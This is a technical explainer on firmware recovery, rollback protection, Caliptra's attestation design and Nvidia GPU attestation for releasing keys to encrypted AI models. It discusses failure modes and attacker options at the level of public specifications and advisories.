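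Someone still has to decide when to raise the counter. Suppose the manufacturer finds a flaw in version 6 and fixes it in version 7. Raising c to 7 blocks the flawed version, but it also makes the server's backup unusable if the backup still holds version 6. If version 7 then becomes corrupted, the server has nothing it may restore and must halt or fetch an image over the network. The owner can avoid this by copying version 7 into the backup region before raising the counter, but a bug that prevents version 7 from booting would then affect both copies.

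MITRE describes two options for when a device raises its rollback counter. The device can raise it as soon as it installs an update. This prevents rollback immediately, but the owner can't return to the last good copy if the update is faulty. The manufacturer can then reissue the old firmware under a new version number. Alternatively, the device can wait for a secure message from a management service, which sends it once the new version appears to have no faults. Until the message arrives, both the owner and an attacker can restore the old version.

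NIST's draft requires an ordinary update mechanism to be capable of preventing unauthorised rollback to a version with a known weakness ("shall"), but only recommends that the recovery process protect against it ("should"). A buyer who wants protection from rollback during recovery therefore has to ask for it separately.

### A recovery mode that checks less

Recovery code is easy to neglect because it runs rarely, and its designers want it to work on a machine where little else does. If it skips some of the checks in the normal boot, an attacker can bypass them just by damaging the firmware enough to trigger recovery.

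The remedy is to make the same checks on every path. On machines that use Boot Guard, *Intel® Boot Guard* requires verification during normal boot, on waking from sleep or hibernation, during updates, and in recovery. *Signed Recovery*, which documents the open-source PC firmware EDK II, describes a recovery module that verifies the signature on each candidate image with the manufacturer's public key. This check is necessary because the image may come from a USB drive or hard disk that anyone could have altered.

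Some manufacturers put the recovery code in memory that nobody can rewrite, so an attacker can't weaken it, but the manufacturer can't fix it either. Chromium's *Firmware Boot and Recovery*, the design for computers that run Google's ChromeOS, accepts this limitation and concludes that the recovery firmware must be correct when the device ships. It adds that users would discover that network recovery was broken only when they needed it to repair their computer. Server owners can at least test recovery on a few machines before depending on it.

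The draft permits one exception to the signature check. A person physically at the machine may install firmware through what NIST calls a secure local update, for example when the normal mechanism can't repair the damage. NIST warns that this exposes the device to rogue administrators and anyone else with physical access. The exception is reasonable in a locked data centre with few staff, but not for equipment in a public place.

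Settings are harder to authenticate than firmware because owners legitimately change them, so there is usually no manufacturer's signature to check. NIST's draft lets a device treat its settings as "known good" after a successful reboot and then back them up. That test catches settings that stop the machine from starting. If an attacker changed the boot order and the machine still started, the new settings would pass, and the device might then back them up.

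The draft also requires a way to restore factory defaults, which the device must protect at least as well as its code. It suggests trying the last known good settings first, then earlier ones, then a copy on the company's servers, and factory defaults if all of these fail. The device should follow a fixed order because a recovery policy stored among the damaged settings could be damaged too. Factory defaults may be less strict than the owner's settings, so the owner has to restore their own settings before putting the server back to work.

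### Repairs that never end

If the restored version has the flaw the attacker used, the attacker can corrupt it again. NIST calls this an attack/recovery cycle in its draft. An administrator can cause one by writing a policy that always restores the same vulnerable version.

If a repair takes 10 minutes and the attacker needs an hour after each boot to corrupt the firmware, the server is down for 10 minutes in every 70, or about 14 per cent of the time. If the attacker can do it within a minute, the server is down for most of the day. The attacker can deny service this way without having to get past a signature check, because the server is unavailable during each repair.

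A retry limit ends a repeated repair cycle. The EDK II recovery module discards an image that fails verification and looks for another, and it aborts if all of them fail. This limits failed attempts but not a cycle in which every repair succeeds, so the device also needs to count its successful repairs over some period.

The limit on repairs helps an attacker who only wants the server offline. If the server in the example is limited to three repairs, the fourth corruption shuts it down four and a half hours after the first boot. Without the limit, it would keep working 86 per cent of the time, even under attack.

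A better design tries a different repair before taking the server offline. After a second corruption, it could fetch a newer image over the network, since restoring the same backup hasn't helped. NIST recommends that devices support both local and network recovery, and the network image needs the same signature check as the local one. If the newer image also fails, the server can fail closed by disconnecting from the network and waiting for an administrator. The administrator then has a log of repeated repairs, which points to a persistent cause such as an attacker or a dying flash chip.

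### When the checking logic can change

Version counters and signature checks help only if the component that applies them works correctly. NIST's draft requires that an attack on the firmware not be enough by itself to defeat the component that detects the attack. Two sets of advisories describe products in which an attacker could bypass or alter the checking logic.

In May 2019, Cisco disclosed CVE-2019-1649, a flaw that could let a local attacker with elevated privileges write modified firmware to a hardware component of its Secure Boot system. Cisco's summary, reproduced in Firmware Security's *Cisco Secure Boot Hardware Tampering Vulnerability (CVE-2019-1649, cisco-sa-20190513-secureboot)* (2019), covers multiple products with hardware-based Secure Boot and lists no workarounds. AusCERT's *Cisco Secure Boot Hardware Tampering Vulnerability* (2019), a redistribution of Cisco's advisory,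 lists patching or upgrading as the remedy. *Security Advisory 2019-012* (2019), from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for EU institutions, warns that an attacker could tamper with boot verification or leave the device unusable until someone replaces hardware. A stored image would not repair a device that needs new hardware.

Supermicro's September 2025 flaws are in the logic that validates firmware for the baseboard management controller, a small computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators control the machine remotely. They could let an attacker install a specially crafted firmware image. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, names one motherboard for each flaw, the X12STW in *CVE-2025-7937* (2025) and the X13SEM-F in *CVE-2025-6198* (2025). *Alert GCSA-25111*, from the Italian research network's GARR CERT, reports that Supermicro released updated firmware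 for the affected models. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation of CVE-2025-6198 in its assessment, which is attached to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025).

The advisories show that such flaws exist in shipped products, but not how common they are. A flaw like this is worse than a corrupted image because a faulty check can accept the attacker's firmware, and the log will then record a normal boot. If the same check also guards the recovery image, the server may install altered firmware when it tries to repair itself.

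Putting the checking logic in permanent memory protects it from alteration but also makes its bugs permanent. Intel keeps part of Boot Guard's logic in a signed module that it can update. In a white paper on hardening that module, Intel (2024) acknowledges that "developing bug-free code is hard" and describes measures to make bugs less exploitable. For example, the module keeps a second copy of the addresses to which its functions should return, and aborts if the two copies differ, because this means one has been overwritten.

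Updating the logic may not secure a server that an attacker may have reached before the patch. The old, faulty logic may install the new version, and altered firmware could report a successful update without performing it. Rewriting such a server's flash chip with an external programmer is safer than relying on the server's own update or recovery mechanism.

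## Caliptra and booting on with attestation disabled

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. Its core measures firmware and attests to it, but leaves repair to other parts of the machine. After certain faults, Caliptra disables attestation by zeroing the secret that its signatures depend on, and the chip keeps running.

Manufacturers build Caliptra into larger chips, such as processors, GPUs, network cards or drive controllers. The design started in the Open Compute Project, where companies share data-centre hardware designs, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group under the Linux Foundation, hosts the code. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification, gives an expected area of less than a square millimetre for the block and calls for manufacturers to use the published design unmodified. Revision 2.1 is still a draft, and some passages have notes about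 missing material.

The specification covers data-centre GPUs, but that does not mean any particular AI chip contains Caliptra. Its contributors include engineers from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but a company can help write a standard without using it in a given product. A buyer can ask the manufacturer, and can also check the chip's certificates, because under the specification these include the name "Caliptra".

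### From device secret to signing key

A TPM keeps its signing key separate from its measurements, so it signs bad measurements the same way it signs good ones. Caliptra uses the measurements to derive its keys, following a Trusted Computing Group standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine).

The process starts with the unique device secret, a random number that the manufacturer stores in scrambled form in the chip's fuses. At a cold reset, which starts the chip as if it had just received power, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the secret. Caliptra uses it once and erases the unscrambled copy. From it, Caliptra derives a series of further secrets, each called a compound device identifier (CDI). If U is the device secret, they are

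C₁ = F(U, fixed label)

C₂ = F(C₁, owner's random value)

C₃ = F(C₂, security settings and hash of the first-stage firmware)

C₄ = F(C₃, hash of the runtime firmware)

C₅ = F(C₄, measurements of the rest of the chip)

F is a keyed one-way function. Anyone who holds C₃ and the firmware hash can compute C₄, but computing C₃ from C₄ is infeasible. The owner's optional random value protects against someone who copied the device secret before the chip was delivered.

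Caliptra recomputes these secrets at every cold reset, and C₄ stays the same if the device, its settings and its firmware have not changed. A different C₄ usually means a different authorised firmware version, since Caliptra rejects firmware without valid signatures.

Each CDI produces a key pair, and each private key signs a certificate for the next public key:

| Key | Derived from | Who signs its certificate |
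|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's device identity | C₁ | The manufacturer |
| Owner's device identity | C₂ | Manufacturer's device identity key |
| First-stage firmware key | C₃ | Owner's device identity key |
| Runtime key | C₄ | First-stage firmware key |
| Leaf key | C₅ | Runtime key |

The leaf key signs the verifier's nonce. The leaf key's certificate lists the measurements of the rest of the chip, and the firmware certificates above it list the measurements of Caliptra itself.

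Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification, the chip's permanent code erases each device identity key as soon as the key has signed the next certificate. The first-stage firmware then does not pass its secret to the runtime firmware. Malicious runtime firmware therefore can't derive the first-stage key and issue itself a new certificate containing the hash of harmless firmware.

### Replacing the secret with zeroes

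CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* describes a command called DISABLE_ATTESTATION. Suppose a GPU with Caliptra has booted normally. Its runtime key has the public half P, and the first-stage key has signed a certificate for P. The host chip now sends the command, and the following happens:

1. Caliptra replaces its current CDI, C₄, with zeroes.
2. It derives a new runtime key from the zeroes. Call the public half Q.
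3. The GPU carries on booting or computing.
4. A verifier sends a nonce. Caliptra signs it with a leaf key that also comes from the zeroes, and signs the leaf certificate with the private key that matches Q.
5. The verifier takes P from the runtime certificate and uses it to check the leaf certificate. The signature does not match, so the verifier rejects the attestation.
6. Someone puts the GPU through a cold reset. Caliptra derives C₄ from the device secret again, and attestation works.

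For steps 4 and 5, CHIPS Alliance says only that all attestations "are expected to fail certificate chain validation". The mismatch between P and Q explains why. No certificate for Q exists, and the runtime firmware can't obtain one from the first-stage key.

The Caliptra specification intends the command that disables attestation for callers that rarely update their software and can't cope with a changing interface. Software that asks for a signature during boot still gets one, so the boot is less likely to stop over a missing signature than if Caliptra returned an error to every request.

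The host chip can query a status field to find out whether attestation is disabled. The reply has a checksum but no signature, so it is useful to a technician at the machine, but a remote verifier has no reason to trust it.

### Booting for diagnosis

The command's stated purpose is to let the chip boot "for diagnostic and error reporting" when Caliptra's firmware cannot load. This is a sensible compromise for a data centre, because a technician can read the logs of a GPU that has booted but may learn very little from one that stopped in its first few milliseconds.

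DISABLE_ATTESTATION can serve this purpose only if the runtime firmware has loaded, because that firmware carries out the command. CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification lists sixteen commands that the permanent code accepts before the firmware loads, and DISABLE_ATTESTATION is not one of them. The command can still help if the firmware loaded once and a later attempt to replace it went wrong.

The chip cannot attest normally after a failed first load either. Caliptra computes C₃ only after it accepts a firmware image, so the keys that depend on C₃ and C₄ don't exist yet. The owner gets much the same result without the command if the host chip is designed to keep booting.

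### Why the verifier must check every signature

A key derived from zeroes is not secret, because the derivation is public and its other inputs are labels and measurements that an outsider may know or guess. In principle, anyone could compute the same private key, so a signature made with it doesn't establish that it came from a particular chip, or from any chip.

Disabling attestation is safe only if the verifier detects the broken chain. According to CHIPS Alliance, the verifier first checks whether the device's identity is trusted, then examines the certificates for the first-stage firmware and runtime firmware and the leaf certificate, and finally confirms that the leaf key signed the nonce.

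A verifier might check only that the manufacturer's certificate is genuine, that the listed measurements match the expected ones, and that the leaf key supplied with the report signed the nonce. A GPU with attestation disabled might pass these checks, since its older certificates are real and its leaf key did sign the nonce. The only fault is in the runtime key's signature on the leaf certificate, which this verifier doesn't check. For this verifier, the GPU has failed open for attestation as well as for computing.

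A verifier can catch the error value that a PC's firmware writes just by comparing register values, but it has to check signatures to detect that Caliptra has disabled attestation. A broken signature chain is also more ambiguous than the error value. It could come from a chip with attestation disabled, a forged report or a damaged certificate, and the verifier has to find out which some other way.

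Caliptra can also report measurements in a signed quote of its registers. According to CHIPS Alliance, the first-stage firmware key signs these quotes, and that key comes from C₃, whereas the command zeroes the current CDI. The statement that all attestations should fail presumably covers quotes too, but the specification does not explain how they would fail. An owner who relies on quotes should disable attestation on a test chip and confirm that the verifier rejects the chip's quotes.

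### Resets and updates that disable attestation

The runtime firmware automatically disables attestation if it detects that a reset interrupted an operation. For example, if the reset came while Caliptra was recording a measurement, its memory may hold an incomplete record, and signing that record could attest to something that never happened.

The reset is a warm reset, which restarts Caliptra's logic but leaves its memory and keys in place. According to CHIPS Alliance's main specification, which is less definite about the result, Caliptra stays operable but "may refuse to wield production assets", which include its signing keys. If the warm reset happens while the permanent code or the firmware is still initialising, Caliptra may not work at all until a cold reset.

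A server that reboots at an unlucky moment could trigger this response without any attack. Someone who controls the reset signal could also trigger it on purpose. They would not gain a valid attestation, but they could deny the owner one until the next cold reset. A cold reset is disruptive when a GPU is in the middle of a long job.

Firmware updates can disable attestation too. Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware while the host chip keeps working, so the new version starts with memory that the old version wrote. If the old version had a flaw, an attacker may have altered that memory, so the new version checks it before use. One check compares the firmware history in memory with the history in a hardware register. If any check fails, Caliptra disables attestation.

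The register holds a cumulative hash, as a TPM's registers do. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a known-bad version B between two good versions, A and C. A chip that went from A to B to C ends with a different value from one that went straight from A to C, although both now run C. A verifier can use the log of updates to find out that B ran and reject the chip.

### The ninth measurement

Before Caliptra's runtime firmware loads, its permanent code can store at most eight measurements from the host chip. The host chip has to record a measurement of any security-sensitive code or settings it loads during this time. If it needs to record more than eight, CHIPS Alliance requires that attestation stay disabled until the next cold reset.

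Disabling attestation prevents the chip from presenting an incomplete list of measurements as complete. If Caliptra instead dropped the measurement that exceeded the limit, the chip would attest to eight good components while a ninth ran unrecorded, and an attacker would try to have malicious code loaded as the ninth.

The ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance instead makes a ninth measurement a fatal error, which stops Caliptra and clears its keys. The chip can't attest in either case, but a fatal error can also stop the chip from booting, depending on how the manufacturer connected Caliptra's error signal. A designer who read only the main specification might not expect the boot to fail.

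Both responses depend on the host chip sending the ninth measurement. Like a TPM, Caliptra can't detect a measurement that is never sent. The main specification's threat table lists manipulated measurements from the host chip but leaves the countermeasures column blank. Caliptra relies on the host chip's earliest code to report every measurement accurately, so a verifier has to trust that code too.

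A manufacturer can usually avoid the limit by loading Caliptra's firmware sooner, because the runtime firmware has room for more records. A chip that always loads nine components before that firmware would fail on every boot, so the manufacturer should find the problem in the laboratory. The manufacturer is more likely to miss the problem if it occurs only with an optional component that some customers enable.

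### Faults that stop Caliptra

Caliptra is stricter when its own cryptography fails a self-test. At power-on, it runs known-answer tests, in which each cryptographic unit processes a fixed input and Caliptra compares the output with a stored answer. The ROM specification lists nineteen tests, covering hashing, signatures and encryption. If a power-on test fails, Caliptra does not boot, and CHIPS Alliance notes that another reset may or may not help.

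Disabling attestation would be a poor response here. A faulty hash unit could cause Caliptra to accept the wrong firmware or record false measurements, and even deriving a new key from a zeroed CDI requires working cryptography. If an algorithm fails a later test, run just before it is used, Caliptra refuses only the operations that depend on that algorithm and can continue with the others.

Caliptra also rejects firmware with a version number below the minimum in its fuses, even if the signature is valid. A manufacturer that prevents rollback elsewhere in the machine can switch this check off with another fuse. Caliptra includes that fuse's setting in the measurements behind C₃, so a verifier can detect that the check is off and can reject the chip.

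Caliptra's response to a bad firmware image depends on when it finds the problem. At a cold reset, no older version is running, and a failed signature check is a fatal error. During an update, the old version is still in memory. In CHIPS Alliance's design, the ROM then restarts the existing firmware without copying the new image and reports a non-fatal error. The chip still works and can attest, but it lacks whatever the update was meant to fix.

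### What the host chip does with an error

The main specification's section on error handling classifies errors as fatal or non-fatal. These terms describe the effect on Caliptra, so a fatal error may not affect the host chip.

Fatal errors include corrupted instruction memory, a watchdog timer that expires twice, failed self-tests, and signs that the firmware has jumped to code it should not be running. Non-fatal errors include malformed requests from the host chip and a failed signature check during an update. In both cases, Caliptra stores the reason in a register that survives a warm reset. Software outside Caliptra can clear that register, so an empty register doesn't prove that no error occurred.

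After a fatal error, Caliptra clears the keys in its key store and raises a signal on a dedicated wire. Most of what follows is up to the manufacturer of the host chip:

- The host chip must treat any unanswered request to Caliptra as failed.
- It *should* connect the fatal-error wire to its own error handling, and may reset Caliptra to recover.
- Connecting the wire for non-fatal errors is optional.

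CHIPS Alliance intends the fatal signal to stop the boot if the host chip cannot submit a measurement, so the whole chip fails closed. Once the chip is running normally, it does not have to handle the error immediately. If a reboot would cause too much downtime, the specification recommends that the host chip be able to warm-reset Caliptra separately.

However, a warm reset probably won't restore attestation, because the permanent code derives keys only at a cold reset and the fatal error has cleared the existing ones. A cloud provider could warm-reset Caliptra, see the error signal disappear, and not discover that no verifier accepts the GPU until a customer next asked for an attestation.

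Two chips with identical copies of Caliptra can therefore behave differently after the same fault. One manufacturer might halt the chip on every fatal error, while another might log the error and continue. To find out what happens, a buyer has to read the host chip's documentation as well as Caliptra's.

### Passive and subsystem modes

Caliptra's first generation has only a passive mode, in which it records what firmware the host chip runs but can't block it. The host chip's own code fetches each piece of firmware, sends its measurement to Caliptra and then starts the firmware. Caliptra controls only its own firmware. CHIPS Alliance states that the 1.x versions are "not capable of providing any enforcement of measurements" for the host chip's firmware.

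The host chip can give Caliptra a signed list of up to 127 approved hashes, and Caliptra reports whether an image's hash is on the list. Code on the host chip then decides whether to act on the result. An attacker who controls that code can ignore the result, though the recorded measurement may still reveal the attack.

Version 2 of Caliptra introduced subsystem mode, which adds a second small processor, the manufacturer control unit, to run the manufacturer's own startup code. Caliptra loads the unit's firmware into memory that the unit cannot yet access, checks the firmware's hash against a signed list, and opens the memory only if the hash matches. Modified firmware never runs, so this part of the chip has verified boot as well as measured boot.

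Caliptra has less control later in the boot process. The control unit fetches firmware for the rest of the chip and submits each image to Caliptra for authorisation. CHIPS Alliance requires that no image run before Caliptra approves it, but the manufacturer has to build the circuitry that enforces this outside the subsystem. The specification provides a wire that can hold a processor back until approval arrives, and includes recommendations for using it.

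Suppose an attacker has altered the firmware that manages a GPU's memory. In passive mode, unless the host chip separately checks the firmware, the GPU runs it and a verifier rejects it afterwards. In subsystem mode, if the circuitry is well built, the GPU never starts the altered firmware. The GPU may be unusable until it gets a good copy, so stronger enforcement makes a reliable source of good firmware more important.

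### Do physical attackers make recovery pointless?

NIST's firmware guidelines cover protection, detection and recovery. Caliptra's core does not handle recovery or much of the update process, but Caliptra's subsystem mode or a separate root-of-trust chip on the circuit board can. CHIPS Alliance argues that this separation does not weaken security, because "a physical adversary can trivially nullify any recovery or update capabilities" wherever they are.

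An attacker with physical access can cut the connection to the backup firmware or remove the flash chip, and no design inside the main chip can prevent that. Detection is easier to protect. If the detector is on a separate chip, an attacker can interfere with the wiring between that chip and the flash memory, but a detector inside the main chip is much harder to reach. There is a reasonable case for putting detection inside the main chip and being less strict about recovery.

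But this attacker can only prevent a repair. Any altered firmware they swap in for Caliptra still has to pass the signature check, so they can leave the owner with a GPU that doesn't work, but they can't get their own code attested as trusted.

The argument also applies only to attackers with physical access to the machine. The same specification's threat model includes remote attackers with privileged access, who can't cut wires. Recovery is still worth having against them, and against ordinary faults in flash memory.

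Moving recovery out of Caliptra's core does no harm if another component provides it. The specification is written on that assumption, but a manufacturer can use passive mode on a board that has no such component. That machine can detect bad firmware but cannot replace it, so the owner has to choose between leaving the chip down and running it without attestation.

In subsystem mode, Caliptra depends on the server's management controller, or a similar component, to send the firmware images. An attacker who takes over that controller remotely can withhold a good image or keep sending bad ones. Caliptra will refuse the bad ones, but the server stays out of service.

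### What the owner loses

DISABLE_ATTESTATION does not slow the host chip down. Suppose a company trains its own models on a thousand GPUs in its own building, and one of them loses the ability to attest after an update. If nobody requests an attestation from that GPU, the company can finish the training run and either do the cold reset at the next maintenance window or skip it altogether.

The company could still lose access to sealed secrets. CHIPS Alliance describes how software can use a TPM or similar device to seal a secret to a particular Caliptra leaf key, and that key is gone once the CDI is zeroed.

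A cold reset may not unlock the secret either. The leaf key depends on the history of updates since the last cold reset, so a chip that went from version A to B to C has a different key after it restarts directly into C. Normally, software predicts the new key and reseals the secret before a planned restart. It can't do this once the CDI is zeroed, because it needs the CDI to predict the key. An unexpected power cut also prevents resealing. The remedy in both cases is to keep another copy of the secret, much as BitLocker users need a recovery key.

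An owner who seals nothing and attests to nobody loses very little when attestation is disabled. They might even prefer it if a truthful report would go to someone they would rather not inform. The host chip can send the command that disables attestation whenever the runtime firmware is running, and a remote party can't tell whether the owner chose this or a badly timed reset caused it. Losing attestation matters to this owner only if something they want depends on it, such as a customer's decryption key or a licence that the chip needs to keep computing.

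## Nvidia data-centre GPUs and keys released only after attestation

A company that has trained a valuable AI model may be willing to run it on a customer's own servers, provided the customer can't copy it. Confidential computing on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs is meant to make that possible. The company delivers the model encrypted and releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation. If attestation were disabled on that machine, the customer would be unable to run the model, whereas an owner who has no use for attestation loses nothing when Caliptra disables it.

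AI companies protect their models by serving them through their own cloud interfaces, but many business customers want to process their data on machines they control. Nvidia presents releasing keys only after attestation as the solution to this conflict.

### A virtual machine that its host cannot read

The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the rest of the server. The host's operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can start and stop the virtual machine but can't read its contents. The design denies them this access because the infrastructure owner controls that software, and Nvidia calls theft of the model's weights by the owner the biggest risk for model providers.

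The GPU has its own confidential mode, in which it exchanges keys with the virtual machine and communicates with it over an encrypted channel. Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service can verify both, warns that a GPU alone is not a complete solution, because the virtual machine on the processor establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data that passes between them. A model provider therefore needs evidence about both the GPU and the virtual machine.

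### One request, from nonce to key

Suppose a customer starts a virtual machine that is to run an encrypted model. The request for the key could go like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The virtual machine collects evidence about itself from the processor. It also asks the GPU for a report, and the GPU signs its measurements together with the nonce.
3. The verifier checks the nonce, the signature, and the chain of certificates that links the GPU's key to Nvidia.
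4. It asks Nvidia's revocation service whether those certificates are still good.
5. It fetches Nvidia's reference values for the GPU's driver and startup firmware, checks their signatures and certificates, and compares them with the measurements.
6. It issues a signed token with the results.
7. A key broker, the service that guards the decryption key, applies the model provider's policy to the token and releases the key into the virtual machine's protected memory.

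Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results in the token. One overall pass or fail covers the whole request, and each GPU has separate entries for the nonce, the report's signature, each certificate chain and the comparison of measurements. The revocation service returns a status of good, revoked or unknown, according to Nvidia's *API Documentation*.

Nvidia signs the reference values and hosts them outside the customer's infrastructure, so an intruder on the customer's network can't rewrite them to match altered firmware.

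The certificates on the reference values can expire. In Intel's sample token, the GPU's certificate lasts until the end of the year 9999, but those for the driver and firmware values expire in late 2027. An unchanged server could therefore pass attestation one day and fail it the next. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends moving to a newer driver or firmware version whose certificate is still valid.

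### Which faults must block the key

Nvidia publishes a reference architecture, a recommended design, for running proprietary models this way. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists faults that an operator should provoke before relying on the system, the result each should produce, and the evidence to keep. The main ones are:

| Fault | Required result | Evidence to keep |
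|---|---|---|
| Unapproved virtual-machine image | No key | The denial, with the image or measurement responsible |
| Altered launch settings, such as the number of virtual processors | No key | The denial, with the changed measurement or build |
| GPU not in confidential mode | Launch, attestation or key release fails closed | The condition of the GPU or host, or the reason for denial |
| Expired or missing supporting data for attestation | Attestation fails before key release | The verifier's error and the item concerned |
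| Key service down, or its policy refuses | The workload fails closed with a useful error | Error type, key, request and policy version |
| Model provider has disabled the key | The model can't decrypt at startup | The denial, key, policy version and startup error |
| Attempt to get in by remote login, debugger or memory dump | The attempt fails, or goes through an emergency procedure that exposes neither model nor key | The denial, and a record free of model data |

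An outage of the key service has the same effect on the workload as an unapproved image, so the operator uses the evidence column to tell which happened. For example, an entry that names the key and the policy version lets an engineer see within minutes that the provider withdrew access and that nobody broke in.

The appendix also includes a test in which an approved virtual machine must attest successfully and receive a harmless sample key. Without this test, a system that refused every request would pass every test on the list.

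Blocking debuggers and remote logins makes faults harder to diagnose. Caliptra's designers let a chip boot with attestation disabled partly so that a technician could inspect it. But a technician with a debugger inside this virtual machine could also read the model, so the operator has to rely on logs, which must be detailed enough to explain a failure.

The error codes from Nvidia's verification service distinguish some causes of failure. The Python edition of Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists separate codes for an unreachable revocation service, a revoked certificate and a certificate whose status is unknown. In each case the service returns the code with an empty set of results, so the key broker has no grounds to release any keys. If the revocation service is unreachable, the operator may only need to wait, but a revoked GPU certificate means replacing the GPU.

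### A repaired GPU that looks altered

Some of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs have produced false alarms that are hard to foresee. When a memory channel in one of these GPUs becomes faulty, diagnostics can permanently disable the channel by programming fuses in the chip. The GPU then works normally, and the owner doesn't have to return it.

The repair also changes the GPU's measurements. Nvidia warns that drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation can fail with a measurement mismatch. The failure is not a security vulnerability, and upgrading the driver resolves it.

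Nvidia says only that the repair *might* be the cause of a mismatch on one of these drivers, so the model provider can't rule out altered firmware. If the provider configured its key broker to ignore mismatches from the affected drivers, a customer with altered firmware could install an old driver and get the key. Requiring the upgrade causes the customer some downtime but keeps the check in place.

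For mismatches in general, Nvidia's troubleshooting guide advises users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and attest again. If the mismatch persists, it advises them to stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner. Nothing in the GPU enforces these steps.

### When one of Nvidia's services is down

An attestation can depend on three services that Nvidia runs, one each for verification, revocation status and reference values. How much an outage matters depends on where the verifier is located.

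Intel's attestation service forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia's remote verifier. If the verifier is unavailable or times out, Intel returns an error and no token, even if its own check of the processor succeeded. After a long delay the nonce may also expire, and the client then has to start again. Intel recommends building retries into the client. It also advises production users to supply an access key, because without one Nvidia does not guarantee availability and may throttle requests, which would affect a virtual machine waiting for its model much as an outage would.

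A local verifier performs the comparison on the customer's side, so the customer doesn't have to call Nvidia's verification service for each attestation. Intel points out that the local verifier still relies on Nvidia for reference values and revocation status. Nvidia's software retries after a network error and aborts the verification if the error persists.

Reference values and revocation status can both come from a cache, but the risks differ. The reference values for a particular driver version are a signed document, and a month-old copy works as well as a new one if its certificate is still valid. Revocation status can change at any time, so a cached response shows only the status when Nvidia issued it.

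Sites with no outside connection need a local source of reference values and revocation data. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that caches both on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it. It may also appeal to customers who would rather not tell Nvidia about each attestation, since Nvidia's cloud service collects IP addresses and unique GPU identities.

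### Who may relax the checks

Nvidia's software separates the policy for checking evidence from the policy for acting on the result. By default, according to Nvidia's *Evidence Policy*, the first policy requires every revocation status to be "good" and the reply to contain the same nonce as the request. Whoever configures the verifier sets this policy and can relax both requirements.

A certificate "on hold" is provisionally revoked. Nvidia uses this status on reference values to mark early-access drivers and firmware, so it doesn't suggest a stolen key. The verifier rejects these certificates unless its user chooses to allow them. Nvidia's *Attestation SDK APIs* describes the same choice and default for an older Python toolkit, which Nvidia has since deprecated. Allowing certificates on hold is reasonable in a laboratory that tests new drivers, but a model provider would want a stronger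 reason to do so because the software is not yet in general release.

*Cached revocation replies.* A stored reply can't contain the nonce of a new request, so anyone who wants to use a cache has to switch off the nonce check. Nvidia offers this for high-performance uses. The drawback is that someone on the network could replay an old "good" reply after a revocation, and Nvidia recommends an encrypted connection as a partial remedy. Nvidia's *OCSP Client* describes an optional cache that keeps each reply for

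min(user's limit, time until the reply's next update)

In Nvidia's sample reply from September 2024, the next update is 24 hours after the reply. With such a reply, a user who sets a one-week limit still gets only one day.

A verifier can check a GPU report collected earlier, but Nvidia's *Command Reference* requires the nonce that belongs to that report. An old report therefore fails if the key broker has issued a new nonce.

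The evidence policy has no setting for a token's age, so the key broker decides how old a token can be. The broker should belong to the model provider or to someone the provider trusts. A broker that accepted an expired token would release a key based on a state the machine may have left hours ago.

The model provider sets the attestation policy, which Nvidia's *Configuring attestation* describes as a short program that reads the verifier's results and must produce "true" for attestation to succeed. The results record whether the revocation nonce matched and include a warning if a certificate was on hold, so the provider can use the policy to limit the customer's choices. For example, a provider that doesn't want keys released based on cached replies can require a matching nonce. This works only if the provider can trust the verifier that signed the results, which is a good reason for the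 provider to run the verifier itself.

Such a program is easy to get slightly wrong. Comparing the measurements produces either "success" or "fail", so a rule that checks only whether a result exists accepts both. A rule that tests every GPU in a list does not detect a GPU missing from the list, so on a server with eight GPUs, the policy should also check that there are eight results.

### A ten-hour outage under two policies

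Suppose a hospital group has 20 servers for running a provider's encrypted model. Its connection to Nvidia's revocation service fails at noon and stays down until 22:00. When it fails, 16 servers are running the model and the other four are due to start at 13:00. One of the 16 crashes at 15:00. The verifier is local and has the reference values on disk. It last received revocation replies for all 20 servers at 08:00, each valid for 24 hours.

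The strict policy requires a fresh reply with a matching nonce for every attestation, while the lenient policy lets the verifier use cached replies up to 12 hours old.

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Four servers due to start at 13:00 | Wait until 22:00 | Start on time |
| Fifteen servers that keep running | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Server that crashes at 15:00 | Down until 22:00 | Restarts at once |
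| Server whose certificate Nvidia revoked at 09:00 | Gets no key | Can get a key until 20:00 |

The strict policy loses 4 × 9 + 1 × 7 = 43 server-hours. The lenient policy loses none in this outage, though a server that crashed at 21:00 would have to wait an hour.

The running servers continue under both policies. The verifier checked them when they started, so they already have the key, and losing contact with Nvidia doesn't remove anything from their memory. For the same reason, a provider that disables a key can't count on stopping a model that is already running. Nvidia's acceptance test for a disabled key checks for a failure at boot or startup.

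A provider that wants more control can require the virtual machine to attest again every hour and to erase the key if attestation fails. The provider has to rely on the software in the virtual machine to erase the key, which is plausible because the verifier measured that software before the key's release. But if all the running servers were due to attest again at 13:00, the strict policy would stop them too. The hospital group would lose 20 × 9 = 180 server-hours, about four times as many, to a network fault unrelated to its servers.

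The lenient policy's risk is less visible because it doesn't depend on an outage. A verifier that uses its cache whenever it can will accept a revoked certificate for up to 12 hours, even when the connection is working. The hospital group could reduce this risk by requesting a fresh reply each time and using the cache only if none arrives. An attacker who can block the connection could still force the verifier to use the cache, so the provider would have to decide how likely that is. A few hours of relying on the cache seems acceptable for a hospital that treats patients with the model's help, but a provider whose weights would be worth stealing even once may well disagree.

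### Why refusal works here

The key broker can keep a customer from using an encrypted model by withholding its key, without making the machine do anything. If the customer cuts the network cable, crashes the verifier or disables the GPU's attestation, the broker doesn't release the key, and the customer still has only the encrypted file.

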